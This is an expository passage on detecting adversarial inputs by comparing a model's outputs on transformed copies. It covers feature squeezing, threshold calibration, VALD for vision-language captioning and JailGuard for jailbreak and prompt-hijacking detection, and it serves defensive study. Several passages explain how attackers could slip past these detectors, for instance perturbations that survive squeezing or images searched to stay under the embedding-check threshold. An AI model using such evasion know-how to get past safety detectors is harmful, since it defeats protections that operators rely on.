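After the model has run on every variant, the adjudicator computes a disagreement score from the outputs. For a classifier, it can compare the top labels, the softmax probabilities or the logits. The choice matters because two outputs can be close on one measure and far apart on another.

### Four ways to compare two outputs

Write $p$ for the softmax probabilities on the original input and $q$ for those on a variant. The simplest criterion is whether both have the same top label:

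$$s_{\text{label}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \arg\max_i p_i = \arg\max_i q_i \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an early detector by Liang and others that classified an image and a quantised, smoothed copy, and flagged the image if the two classes differed. With two runs, this criterion needs no threshold, and it works with services that return only a label. But it ignores confidence. If the probabilities are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) on the original and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) on the copy, the labels agree even though the top probability has fallen from near certainty to almost chance. Probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) count as a disagreement, although they are almost the same.

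The $L_1$ distance used in feature squeezing, $\lVert p - q \rVert_1$, runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 2 when each run puts all its probability on a different class. The first pair above scores 1.28 and the second 0.04, so here the $L_1$ distance ranks the pairs in the opposite order to the label check. One limitation is that only the size of a change matters, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 counts as much as a fall from 0.10 to 0.

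The Kullback-Leibler divergence looks at ratios instead:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

Like the $L_1$ distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0 for identical probabilities, but it has no upper limit. Suppose the original gives (0.90, 0.10). If the variant gives (0.10, 0.90), the $L_1$ distance is 1.60 and the divergence is 1.76. If the variant gives (0.001, 0.999), the $L_1$ distance rises only to 1.80, while the divergence rises to 5.89. The divergence is therefore good at singling out variants that give almost no probability to the original's answer. Its value depends on the order of the two runs, so the operator has to fix which comes first.

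The change in the logit margin uses the raw class scores $z$. If $a$ is the top class on the original, then

$$m_a(x) = z_a(x) - \max_{j \neq a} z_j(x), \qquad s_m = m_a(x) - m_a(T(x)) .$$

The margin $m_a$ is the logit of class $a$ minus the highest other logit, so it is negative on a variant with a different top label. When the model is very sure, the margin can change substantially while the probabilities barely move. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 10 to 6 gives an $L_1$ distance of only 0.005, whereas a fall from 2 to −2 gives 1.52. Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019), in *HAWKEYE*, argue that subtracting probabilities loses information in this way, and they subtract logits instead. The softmax function itself preserves the gaps between logits, because $\ln(p_a / p_b) = z_a - z_b$, so an operator who receives unrounded probabilities can recover the margin. But logits have no fixed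 scale, so a threshold tuned for one model means little for another.

A large margin $m_a$ also makes the label harder to change. Let $L$ be the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the logits can change as the input moves. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses an earlier result that no perturbation with $L_2$ length below $m_a / (\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can change the label. For an $L_\infty$ limit, 2 replaces $\sqrt{2}$. For deep networks, $L$ is hard to calculate, and a cautious estimate can make this bound very small.

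The direction the logits move can matter as well as the distance. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes a test by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that adds random noise repeatedly and records how the gap between the logits of each pair of classes changes. These changes have a consistent direction on attacked images but not on ordinary ones. Averaging over many draws of noise should therefore cancel the changes on ordinary images and keep those on attacked images, but each draw requires another run of the model.

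Suppose a classifier assigns the classes dog, fox and cat probabilities of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on the original input, (0.86, 0.11, 0.03) on a compressed copy and (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) on a smoothed copy.

| Compared with the original | Compressed copy | Smoothed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | same | different |
| $L_1$ distance | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.007 | 0.80 |
| Fall in the logit margin | 0.36 | 3.19 |

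All four criteria single out the smoothed copy. Whether the system answers depends on how the adjudicator combines the two comparisons and where it sets the threshold.

### The detector of Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues measure the $L_1$ distance between the prediction on the original and the prediction on each squeezed copy, and keep the largest:

$$s_{\text{joint}} = \max_k \; \lVert f(x) - f(T_k(x)) \rVert_1 .$$

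They chose the maximum because different squeezers undo different attacks, and they expected the squeezer that worked to produce the largest distance. But on an ordinary image, the maximum picks out the squeezer that did the most damage.

Their joint detector for CIFAR-10 has a threshold of 1.14. In the example above, the distances are 0.08 and 1.20, so the maximum exceeds the threshold and the adjudicator flags the image. The mean distance is 0.64, so an adjudicator that compared the mean with the same threshold would answer. A majority vote on labels would also answer, because two of the three runs output "dog". If an attacker had altered the image and only smoothing removed the perturbation, using either the mean or the vote would release the wrong answer. But if smoothing had merely erased the detail that distinguishes a dog from a fox, using the maximum would flag a legitimate image.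 The comparison is slightly biased against the mean, because an operator who used it would set the threshold from the mean distances of ordinary images, and that threshold would be lower than 1.14.

To set the thresholds, Xu and colleagues collected equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, between 900 and 1,100 of each per dataset, and split them randomly into two halves. They used the first half to choose a threshold that at most 5% of the ordinary images exceeded, and the second half to measure the detector. The attacked images played no part in setting the threshold, but they did influence the choice of squeezers, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations and reported the one that did best against these same attacks. The detection rates may therefore be slightly too high.

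| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 20.0% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 84.5% | 22.2% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 85.9% | 25.0% | 8.33% |

The failed attacks are altered images that did not produce the error the attacker wanted. Flagging them can still reveal that someone is trying.

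The averages combine very different detection rates for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every successful $L_2$ attack by Carlini and Wagner, but only 20.8% of those made with the fast gradient sign method. The reported rates are consistent with a test group of 48 such images, of which 20.8% would be ten. The detector flagged 55.0% of the successful attacks that repeat the gradient step many times, which is also a lower rate than for most attacks. Xu and colleagues were surprised that these older attacks were the hardest to detect, and suspect that the size of the perturbations is the cause. On CIFAR-10, the fast gradient sign perturbations had an average $L_2$ length of 0.863, about three times that of Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack. Larger perturbations are more likely to survive every squeezer, and then the outputs agree on the wrong answer.

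### What the threshold shows about a transformation

A transformation that is too strong also ruins the criterion. Xu and colleagues needed the thresholds below to keep false flags to about 5% on CIFAR-10 with a single variant.

| Variant | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5-bit colour | 0.3301 | 30.9% |
| 4-bit colour | 0.7930 | 44.6% |
| 3-bit colour | 1.7822 | 40.9% |
| 2-bit colour | 1.9967 | 2.2% |
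| 1-bit colour | 1.9997 | 1.3% |
| 2×2 median | 1.1296 | 83.6% |
| 3×3 median | 1.9431 | 48.6% |

The 1-bit threshold of 1.9997 means that about one ordinary image in twenty scores almost 2, because the model is nearly certain of one class on the original and of another on the copy. If squeezing an attacked image reverses the attack and changes the probabilities from (0.01, 0.99) to (0.99, 0.01), the score is 1.96, which is below the threshold, so the image passes. The detector missed every Carlini and Wagner attack at this setting, although some of the squeezed images may well have had the right label.

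A low threshold shows only that the transformation hardly affects ordinary images. Five-bit colour has the lowest threshold in the table but misses more than two-thirds of the attacks, because it hardly affects many attacked images either. Xu and colleagues nevertheless write that a lower threshold is always preferable because it makes the detector more sensitive.

Using a single threshold for several variants also wastes information. In the joint detector for CIFAR-10, the threshold of 1.14 is close to the one for the median filter alone. With 5-bit colour, the distance for an ordinary image rarely exceeds 0.33, so a distance of 0.9 on that copy would be very unusual, yet it is still below the joint threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest separate thresholds as future work. One option is to give each of $K$ variants a threshold that at most $5\%/K$ of ordinary images exceed, so that at most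 5% exceed at least one threshold. With three variants, at most 1.67% of ordinary images can exceed each threshold. This raises all the thresholds, so whether detection improves would depend on the data.

### Calibrating the threshold

Choosing a threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs amounts to taking a quantile. To calibrate for a false flag rate $\alpha$, the operator collects $n$ ordinary inputs, computes their scores and sorts them from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$. The threshold is

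$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

The $n+1$ is the finite-sample correction. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). It exceeds $\tau$ only if it takes one of the top $n+1-k$ places, which has probability

$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 100 ordinary inputs and a target of 5%, $k$ is 96. Without the correction, five of the 100 scores would exceed the threshold, and the expected false flag rate would be 6 in 101, or 5.9%. With only 20 inputs, the corrected rule uses the highest score as the threshold, because letting even one score exceed it would give an expected rate of 9.5%. With fewer than 19 inputs, even the highest score is too low a threshold to guarantee a rate of 5%. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 inputs.

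The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 500 inputs, the true rate can easily be a percentage point above or below 5%. This variation may partly explain why Xu and colleagues measured 8.33% on ImageNet. With about 450 ordinary images in each half, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 1.5 points, but the excess over the target was 3.33 points, more than twice that. The missing finite-sample correction accounts for only about 0.2 points.

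*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the plain quantile without the correction. Its score counts internal features associated with attacks, but the calibration works the same way. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the paper claims that at most 2% of clean samples are falsely flagged. This limit holds for the images used to set the threshold, but only approximately for new images, and only if they resemble the calibration images.

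Some detectors set the cut-off using the mean and standard deviation instead of a quantile. Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), in *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, rotate an image in half-degree steps and track the model's confidence in the label it gave the original. In one attacked image, the first half-degree cut the confidence in "submarine" from about 73% to 13%. They set the cut-off at the mean change on clean images plus $N$ standard deviations, and repeat the test over 60 angles because a single comparison proved unreliable. On new images, the method detected fast gradient sign attacks that were not designed to evade it with 96.85% accuracy. But the false flag rate for a given $N$ depends on how the scores are distributed. With $N = 3$, about 0.1% of scores exceed the cut-off if they follow a bell curve, but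 up to 10% may do so under other distributions. Disagreement scores tend to cluster near zero with a long tail, so a quantile is safer.

Lowering the false flag rate also lowers the detection rate. To compare their detector with the autoencoder defence MagNet, Xu and colleagues raised their thresholds until both methods had the same false flag rate. On MNIST, at a false flag rate of 0.40%, their detector caught 78.8% of successful attacks, down from 98.2% at the original setting, while MagNet caught 95.6%. On CIFAR-10, at a false flag rate of 1.28%, their detector caught 61.9%, down from 84.5%, while MagNet caught 50.5%. Published detection rates are therefore hard to compare unless the false flag rates match. Even a 5% false flag rate can be too high for a busy service.

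### When the data shift

The ranking argument assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. A change of camera, lighting or user population can break this assumption even without an attack. If the new images are darker or blurrier, the model may be less stable on them, raising their scores so that more than 5% exceed the old threshold. If the new images are cleaner, the false flag rate falls, and the operator could lower the threshold to catch more attacks.

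Koo and colleagues show that ordinary camera problems can often set off an attack detector. They trained a small network to spot attacks from the logit differences between an image and its quantised copy, then tested it on images with no attack in them. On ImageNet, it flagged 82.2% of darkened images, 85.6% of images with a patch of random noise and 77.8% of images dotted with small black squares. They count this as a success because such images can also mislead the classifier. But a flag is a false alarm whenever the classifier still labels the image correctly, and a camera with a dirty lens would produce false alarms continuously.

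An operator can recalibrate on recent inputs, but attacks among those inputs would push the threshold up. Attacks themselves also break exchangeability. *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale* (Dong, Bresson and Boström, 2025) uses this to detect attacks in sequences of images, with a running statistic that grows when the embeddings stop looking like draws from a fixed source. Calibration on ordinary inputs controls only the false flag rate, not the share of attacks above the threshold, and an attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that stays below it.

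### One threshold for small and large perturbations

A threshold that works for one size of perturbation may fail for another. Koo and colleagues tested feature squeezing on MNIST against gradient sign attacks of different sizes. One threshold detected 91% of attacks when the perturbation was 32 brightness steps per pixel, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. The same threshold detected 58% of attacks when the perturbation was 2 steps. Lowering the threshold to detect 90% of these smaller attacks raised the false positive rate to 17.9%. On ImageNet, a threshold low enough for comparably high detection flagged 80.8% of ordinary images.

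Small perturbations probably escape detection because they often move the image only just across a class boundary. An attacked image with probabilities of (0.45, 0.55) might return to (0.60, 0.40) after squeezing, for an $L_1$ distance of 0.30. A more forceful attack that goes from (0.02, 0.98) back to (0.95, 0.05) scores 1.86. Squeezing reverses the attack in both cases, but only the second score stands out from those of ordinary images. In the fast gradient sign attacks on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the perturbation was too large for the squeezers to remove. Lowering the threshold can catch more of the weak attacks, but it also flags more ordinary images and doesn't help with attacks that survive squeezing.

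For feature squeezing on ImageNet, Koo and colleagues found an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.43, far below the 0.94 that Xu and colleagues reported. AUROC is a common summary of a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.43 is worse than guessing, which gives 0.5. The two groups used different classifiers, but the difference in attacks more likely explains the gap. Koo and colleagues used only gradient sign attacks, the family Xu and colleagues had done worst against, whereas six of the nine ImageNet attacks in Xu and colleagues' test came from Carlini and Wagner.

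The detection rate of the trained detector that Koo and colleagues propose as a replacement still depends on the size of the attack. With a quantisation step of 64, the detector caught all fast gradient sign attacks of 32 steps on MNIST but only 16.7% of those of 2 steps. They argue that this matters little on MNIST, where few attacks of 2 steps succeed. On ImageNet, more than 85% of attacks already succeed at 2 steps, and the detector flagged 18.2% of ordinary images. Requiring two detectors with different quantisation steps to agree before raising a flag cut this to 8.8%, but then about 40% of attempted attacks at 2 steps fooled the classifier undetected. Koo and colleagues recommend combining the detector with a classifier trained to withstand small perturbations.

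### Natural mistakes and attacks

A model can be unstable even on an unaltered image. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) uses one test to detect errors on both unaltered and adversarial images. The test flips the image left to right, runs the classifier again and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original's probabilities to those of the flipped copy. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the answer is rejected. Flipping doesn't remove any detail. The test relies on the observation that a flip tends to leave correct answers unchanged but often changes wrong ones.

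The test separated attacks from ordinary images well. Against untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on ImageNet, flipping the image gave an AUROC of 0.966, enlarging it by 5% gave 0.964, and changing its brightness curve gave 0.941. Averaging the divergence over several transformations, or taking the maximum, worked about as well as using just one. Other measures of distance between the probabilities gave similar results, so the choice of measure may matter less than having the full set of probabilities.

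For natural errors, the second run adds little. On ImageNet, the divergence had an AUROC of 0.852 for telling wrong answers from right ones, while the top probability on the original alone had 0.842. On two smaller datasets, with classifiers fine-tuned on adversarial examples, the top probability did slightly better than the divergence. But the top probability fails against an attacker who aims for confident mistakes. When Bahat and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 attacks more confident, it became no better than guessing, while the divergence kept working, though this attacker did not know about the flip.

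A small neural network given the logits from several transformations improved detection of natural errors to 0.875. Bahat and colleagues use it only for natural errors because an attacker can fool a trained detector along with the classifier. The same concern applies to the network in *HAWKEYE*.

On CIFAR-10, flipping gave similar results whether or not the classifier had seen flipped images during training. Bahat and colleagues suggest that such training doesn't make flipping useless because it teaches the model to give each version the right label, without forcing it to treat two versions of one image alike.

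*Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) notes that detectors built for attacks also commonly flag ordinary images that the model has misclassified. A detector evaluated only on ordinary images that the model gets right will therefore show a lower false flag rate than it would on real traffic.

Bahat and colleagues also divide every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. As $T$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the top class, so comparing probabilities becomes the same as comparing labels. When $T$ is high, the probabilities change almost in proportion to small changes in the logits, so comparing them is more like comparing logits. Lowering $T$ to about 0.15 made their detector harder for an informed attacker to evade.

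### Labels on text

Text classifiers can use the label criterion too. *VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) compares the label of an input text with the labels of transformed versions, and uses a vote to decide whether the text is adversarial. It uses hard labels, which are labels without probabilities, and needs no training on original or attacked texts. For example, if a classifier labels a film review negative but labels most versions with a few words changed positive, the negative label probably depended on something unusual in the original wording. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) also substitutes words at random and takes a vote.

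Both methods discard any information in the probabilities, so they can miss attacks that a comparison of probabilities would detect. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) gives an example, although it compares two models instead of two versions of a text. An attacker had altered a favourable film review to read "a delightful childish trifle that can bring laughter and a smile". Both models labelled it negative, so a label check would have found no disagreement. But the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their probabilities was above the threshold, so the method flagged the review.

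With many variants, voting also discards the spread of the outputs. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) made 100 transformed copies of each MNIST digit and trained a second classifier on the distribution of their softmax probabilities. On clean images, the second classifier's accuracy kept improving with more copies after voting's had levelled off.

### Detectors since 2025

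Feature squeezing is still used, mostly as a baseline for newer detectors. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) calls it one of the best-established methods of its kind, but says its main limits are that attackers can evade it and that it applies only to image classifiers. Methods such as *VoteTRANS* suggest that the second limit comes from the image filters, not from comparing outputs.

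In *KoALA* (2025), feature squeezing performed unevenly against attacks on CIFAR-10 that changed each pixel by at most 2 brightness steps. It caught few fast gradient sign attacks, as in 2017, but it also caught few Carlini and Wagner attacks, although the original detector had caught nearly all of them. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues had tuned their attacks to produce confident errors, which give large $L_1$ distances. *KoALA* also found that MagNet missed many attacks that took repeated gradient steps.

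The name "feature squeezing" can refer to different detectors. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses only the 2×2 median filter for its baseline and sets the threshold at a false flag rate of 20%. The looser threshold should raise detection, while dropping the other squeezers should lower it, so readers can infer little from the baseline's results about the joint detector with a 5% target.

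Newer detectors often still rely on disagreement but compare different things. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between the layers of one model and calibrates on ordinary inputs only. *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2025) runs a second model with a different architecture or training method and measures that model's confidence in the first model's answer. This confidence tends to be low on adversarial examples and high on ordinary ones.

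*AEGIS* (2026) lists entropy, prediction variance and label inconsistency among the measures in current use. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes, so it can be high even when the variants agree. If every variant gives (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is at its maximum and every $L_1$ distance is 0. An operator who wants to flag ambiguous images as well as unstable ones therefore needs both entropy and a measure of disagreement. *AEGIS* criticises most transformation-based detectors for relying on a few such measures and ignoring whether the predicted content makes sense in the scene.

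*Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* reports that existing detection methods often become much less effective on adversarially trained models, which have learned from attacked images. Such a model changes its output less when an input changes slightly. An attack that still succeeds probably needs a larger or more stable perturbation, so mild squeezing is less likely to produce a visible disagreement.

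## Measuring agreement on embeddings and free-text answers

A classifier picks from a fixed list, so two runs that agree return the same label. A model that writes captions or replies can give the same answer in different words. It may describe an image as "a dog catching a frisbee on a lawn" and a blurred copy as "a brown dog jumps for a frisbee". These captions agree, but an adjudicator that looked for identical text would flag this image, along with almost every other ordinary input. Comparing probabilities is also awkward, because a language model assigns them to the next word, and once two replies differ by a word, their next words are no longer comparable.

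The usual solution is to turn each output into an embedding and compare directions. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} .$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling either vector changes nothing, because only the direction counts.

An adjudicator can compare embeddings of either the images or the finished replies. Image embeddings come from the vision encoder, the part of a vision-language model that turns a picture into numbers, so they are available before the model writes anything. Comparing them takes much less compute than comparing replies, which requires the model to write a reply for every variant and a separate text encoder to embed each one. However, only comparing replies covers the whole model, because image embeddings can't reveal errors that arise after the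 vision encoder.

### VALD's check on image embeddings

VALD, the system by Kadvil, Fares and Tal, compares embeddings at both points. It defends against images altered to make the model describe something that isn't there. The first check is meant to clear ordinary images with little computation.

1. Make ten variants with large random crops, masks that suppress scattered pixels, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression.
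2. Pass the original and the variants through the vision encoder in a single batch, which gives the embeddings $z(x), z(T_1(x)), \dots, z(T_{10}(x))$.
3. Average the similarities between the original and the variants:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \operatorname{sim}\big(z(x), z(T_k(x))\big).$$

4. If $\bar{s} \ge \tau$, treat the image as clean and return the model's answer to the original. If $\bar{s} < \tau$, treat it as suspect and continue.

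Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images and allow 5% of them to fail. They write the test in terms of similarities, as above, but define $\tau$ as the 95th percentile of distances. Taken literally, this compares a similarity with a distance, and the two run in opposite directions. Using the 95th percentile of similarities instead would flag 95% of clean images. A consistent test flags an image when its average distance, $1 - \bar{s}$, exceeds the 95th percentile of clean distances, or equivalently when $\bar{s}$ falls below the 5th percentile of clean similarities.

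The threshold also depends on the source of the clean images. Kadvil and colleagues calibrated it on MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, then applied it to another, Flickr8k. It still caught nearly all attacked images but flagged more of the clean ones.

### How a mean can hide an outlier

Suppose nine of the ten variants have a similarity of 0.97 to the original and the tenth has 0.40. The average is

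$$\frac{9 \times 0.97 + 0.40}{10} = 0.913 ,$$

which passes a threshold of 0.90. As with a mean of $L_1$ distances, this can hide the one variant on which the transformation removed the attack. In VALD, the image would skip all later checks, and the system would release the attacker's caption.

Using the lowest similarity instead of the mean would catch this image. However, on clean images the lowest similarity usually comes from the harshest transformation, so the threshold for the minimum has to be lower. If that threshold were 0.80, an image with ten similarities of 0.88 would pass, although the mean test would flag it. The minimum is therefore better than the mean at detecting a large shift in one variant, but worse at detecting a small shift in all of them. An operator could run both tests and allow each to flag 2.5% of clean images, which keeps the total at 5% or less.

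### From eleven captions to one

For a suspect image, VALD asks the model for a short description of the original and of each variant, making eleven captions. It embeds them with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. It then applies a test that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JAILGUARD*, devised for attacks on chatbots. With $V_i$ for the embedding of reply $i$, the test computes

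$$S_{i,j} = \cos(V_i, V_j), \qquad Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{i,k}}{\sum_m |S_{i,m}|}, \qquad D_{i,j} = \sum_k Q_i(k) \ln \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)} .$$

The matrix $S$ holds the similarity of every pair of replies. Dividing a row by its sum turns it into a profile $Q_i$, which shows how reply $i$ relates to all the others. $D_{i,j}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between profiles $Q_i$ and $Q_j$. If any divergence reaches the threshold, the test flags the input. Cosines can be negative, and the logarithm is then undefined, so an implementation needs a rule for them, such as replacing negative cosines with a small positive number.

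A threshold on $D$ is hard to interpret, but simple cases help. Zhang and colleagues use eight replies and a threshold of 0.02 for text. The table shows how dissimilar replies from different groups must be before the test flags them, assuming that replies within a group are identical.

| Pattern among eight replies | Flagged if the similarity between differing replies is below about |
|---|---|
| Two groups of four | 0.82 |
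| Seven alike, one different | 0.75 |
| All eight equally different from one another | 0.69 |

The test is therefore most sensitive to an even split. It is less sensitive to general scatter, because the profiles look alike when every reply differs from the others by the same amount. It can still flag an input because of a single odd reply, which an average might hide.

If all divergences are below the threshold, VALD returns the caption of the original. Another 0.5–1% of the clean images pass at this step. For the rest, the language model Gemma-3-27B reads the eleven captions, without seeing the image, and writes a new one. Its instructions are to keep what most captions mention and to drop details that appear only in the original's caption. In one example, the original's caption described a coconut beauty product, while the other captions described a snow-covered bench among trees. The merged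 caption described the bench.

VALD thus repairs suspect answers instead of withholding them, so every image gets a caption without human review. This makes a false flag fairly harmless, since it adds time but doesn't lose the answer. When Kadvil and colleagues merged captions for every image, flagged or not, LLaVA's captions for clean images became slightly more similar to human-written ones, with the similarity score rising from 0.723 to 0.733.

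Kadvil and colleagues tested three small vision-language models on 1,000 COCO images. The scores in the table are Sentence-BERT similarities between the model's caption and a human one. MF-ii targets the vision encoder directly, while M-Attack does not need access to the model.

| Model | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged | Score under MF-ii, without and with VALD | Score under M-Attack, without and with VALD |
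|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 99.1–99.8% | 0.268, 0.716 | 0.360, 0.673 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.7–99.9% | 0.217, 0.706 | 0.261, 0.655 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 91.2–98.7% | 0.534, 0.711 | 0.484, 0.689 |

On clean images without a defence, the three models scored between 0.703 and 0.723, so VALD recovered most of the loss. The detection figures include attacks that barely changed the caption, and Kadvil and colleagues say that most of the missed attacks were of this kind. Their results support this, since even for Qwen3-VL, where detection was weakest, sending every attacked image to the merging step raised scores by at most 0.002.

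Captioning one image with LLaVA took 1.8 seconds without a defence and 1.9 seconds with the embedding check. An image that went through every stage took 22.9 seconds, including 18.0 seconds to caption the variants. The average time per image therefore depends mostly on how many images fail the first check.

Kadvil and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the embedding check. M-Attack comes closest, because it uses random crops to build the perturbation. With crops as the only transformation, VALD scored 0.359 against it, no better than the 0.360 without a defence. With blur alone, it scored 0.707. VALD with the full mixture still flagged 99.5% of these images on LLaVA, presumably because the blurred, masked and compressed copies pulled the average down. An attacker could also include those transformations and search for an image whose embedding is wrong but close to the embeddings of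 its variants. If the search succeeded, the wrong caption would pass the first check.

### JailGuard

JailGuard, the detector by Zhang and colleagues, looks for two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it would normally refuse. A hijacking attack adds an instruction that makes the model do a different task, such as a line in a spam message that leads a filter to answer "not spam". Zhang and colleagues argue that both depend on carefully constructed wording or pixels, so small changes are more likely to break an attack than to change the answer to an ordinary request.

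They wrote 18 transformations, called mutators. Eight change text by inserting, deleting or replacing characters, adding punctuation, swapping in synonyms, or translating the prompt into another language and back. Two of these eight count words, pick out the three sentences with the highest totals of frequent words, and change characters there five times as often. They target these sentences because many jailbreaks are long role-playing scripts that repeat a character's name and rules. The ten image mutators include flips, rotation, cropping, masking, blur and posterising.

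By default, JailGuard makes eight variants and draws a mutator for each at random. For text, it uses targeted insertion 52% of the time, and punctuation insertion and translation 24% each. For images, it uses blur, rotation and posterising. It compares the eight replies using the divergence test above, with thresholds of 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images. JailGuard also flags an input when every reply contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", because if the mutators break a jailbreak in all eight variants, the model refuses every time and the replies agree almost perfectly.

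Zhang and colleagues collected 11,000 items with 15 types of attack and kept only attacks that had worked on GPT-3.5 or MiniGPT-4, two models from 2023.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and ordinary inputs | 4,000 and 6,000 | 400 and 600 |
| Accuracy | 86.14% | 82.90% |
| Attacks flagged | 86.10% | 88.25% |
| Ordinary inputs flagged | 13.83% | about 20.7% |

JailGuard flagged about one ordinary text prompt in seven and one ordinary image in five. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 60% accurate on this mix. The results may be somewhat too good, because Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of mutators using 70% of the same data. The 15 types are unequally represented, and one contributed only two prompts.

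Using more variants raised the detection rate but also produced more false flags. In a smaller test on 1,000 text items, going from 2 variants to 32 raised the detection rate from 66.25% to 100%, but accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then fell. Eight replies form 28 pairs and 32 replies form 496, so with more variants an ordinary prompt is more likely to produce a pair that looks different enough to be flagged. Checking a prompt with eight variants took 3,600 to 4,000 tokens (the word pieces by which providers charge), or about one US cent at GPT-3.5 prices.

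Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the divergence test with a search for refusal phrases, using the same variants. The search flagged only 41.80% of attacks, while the divergence test flagged 86.10%. Many hijacked replies contain nothing that a model would refuse to write, so the variants that break the attack don't produce a refusal either. Part of the gap arises because the divergence test flags more prompts in general, including more ordinary ones than the search, which flagged only about 5% of them.

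### Where the ways of judging text go wrong

JailGuard embeds a reply by averaging its word vectors. The average ignores word order, so "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" get the same embedding. It also dilutes small changes that matter. As a simple model, suppose each word's vector is at right angles to all the others, and take a reply of 20 different words. Changing "two" to "three" leaves a cosine similarity of 19/20, or 0.95, with the original reply. Adding "not" leaves $\sqrt{20/21}$, or about 0.98. If the other seven replies are identical, JailGuard flags the odd one only when its similarity to them is below about 0.75, so it would miss both changes. In practice, the vectors for "two" and "three" are probably close together, which makes that change even harder to detect.

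The opposite error occurs when replies have the same meaning but different wording. Zhang and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole. For over 70% of the variants, the model simply answered that it is at the South Pole. For a few, it also explained where the Arctic is. The divergence was 0.11, more than five times the threshold, so JailGuard flagged a harmless question that the model had answered correctly.

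An encoder such as Sentence-BERT reads words in context and should handle paraphrase and word order better. But it still compresses a whole caption into one vector, and captions of similar scenes have similar vectors. In an example from Kadvil and colleagues, a weak attack changed the caption from a man standing in a field with two cows to a man in a field with an apple in his hand and a cow in the background. They consider this change minor, but it matters if the question is how many cows there are. Their evaluation has the same problem because it also uses Sentence-BERT to produce the scores. A caption with the wrong number of cows may score only slightly lower, and small differences between scores are weak evidence of whether the details are right.

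Entailment is a stricter criterion. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An adjudicator can use a model trained to recognise entailment and count two replies as agreeing only if each entails the other. Paraphrases should then agree, while "there are two cows" and "there are three cows" (meaning exactly three) disagree, as do a statement and its negation, however similar their embeddings.

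Replies often differ in detail. "A brown dog on a beach" entails "a dog on a beach", but not the reverse, so a two-way entailment test would flag a caption for mentioning a colour. Flagging only contradictions would avoid this, but it can miss the attacks that matter most. In one attacked image from Kadvil and colleagues, LLaVA described a dog with a frisbee as a red fire hydrant. This does not contradict the correct caption, because a photograph could contain both a dog and a hydrant. Comparing embeddings would probably have separated the two captions easily. Long replies are also a problem, because one extra sentence is enough to break two-way entailment. Splitting replies into separate claims would help, but the number of comparisons grows quickly.

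The third option is to ask a language model whether the replies agree. SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that Kadvil and colleagues use for comparison, uses a judge model to check whether the original's caption means the same as each variant's, and picks a caption from the larger group. A judge model can treat "car" and "vehicle" as equivalent, ignore an extra adjective and still flag a changed number, at least if its instructions specify which differences matter. But it is slower than comparing vectors, and it can make mistakes. SmoothVLM took 52.7 seconds per image when run with as many variants as VALD and with the model VALD uses for merging as its judge.

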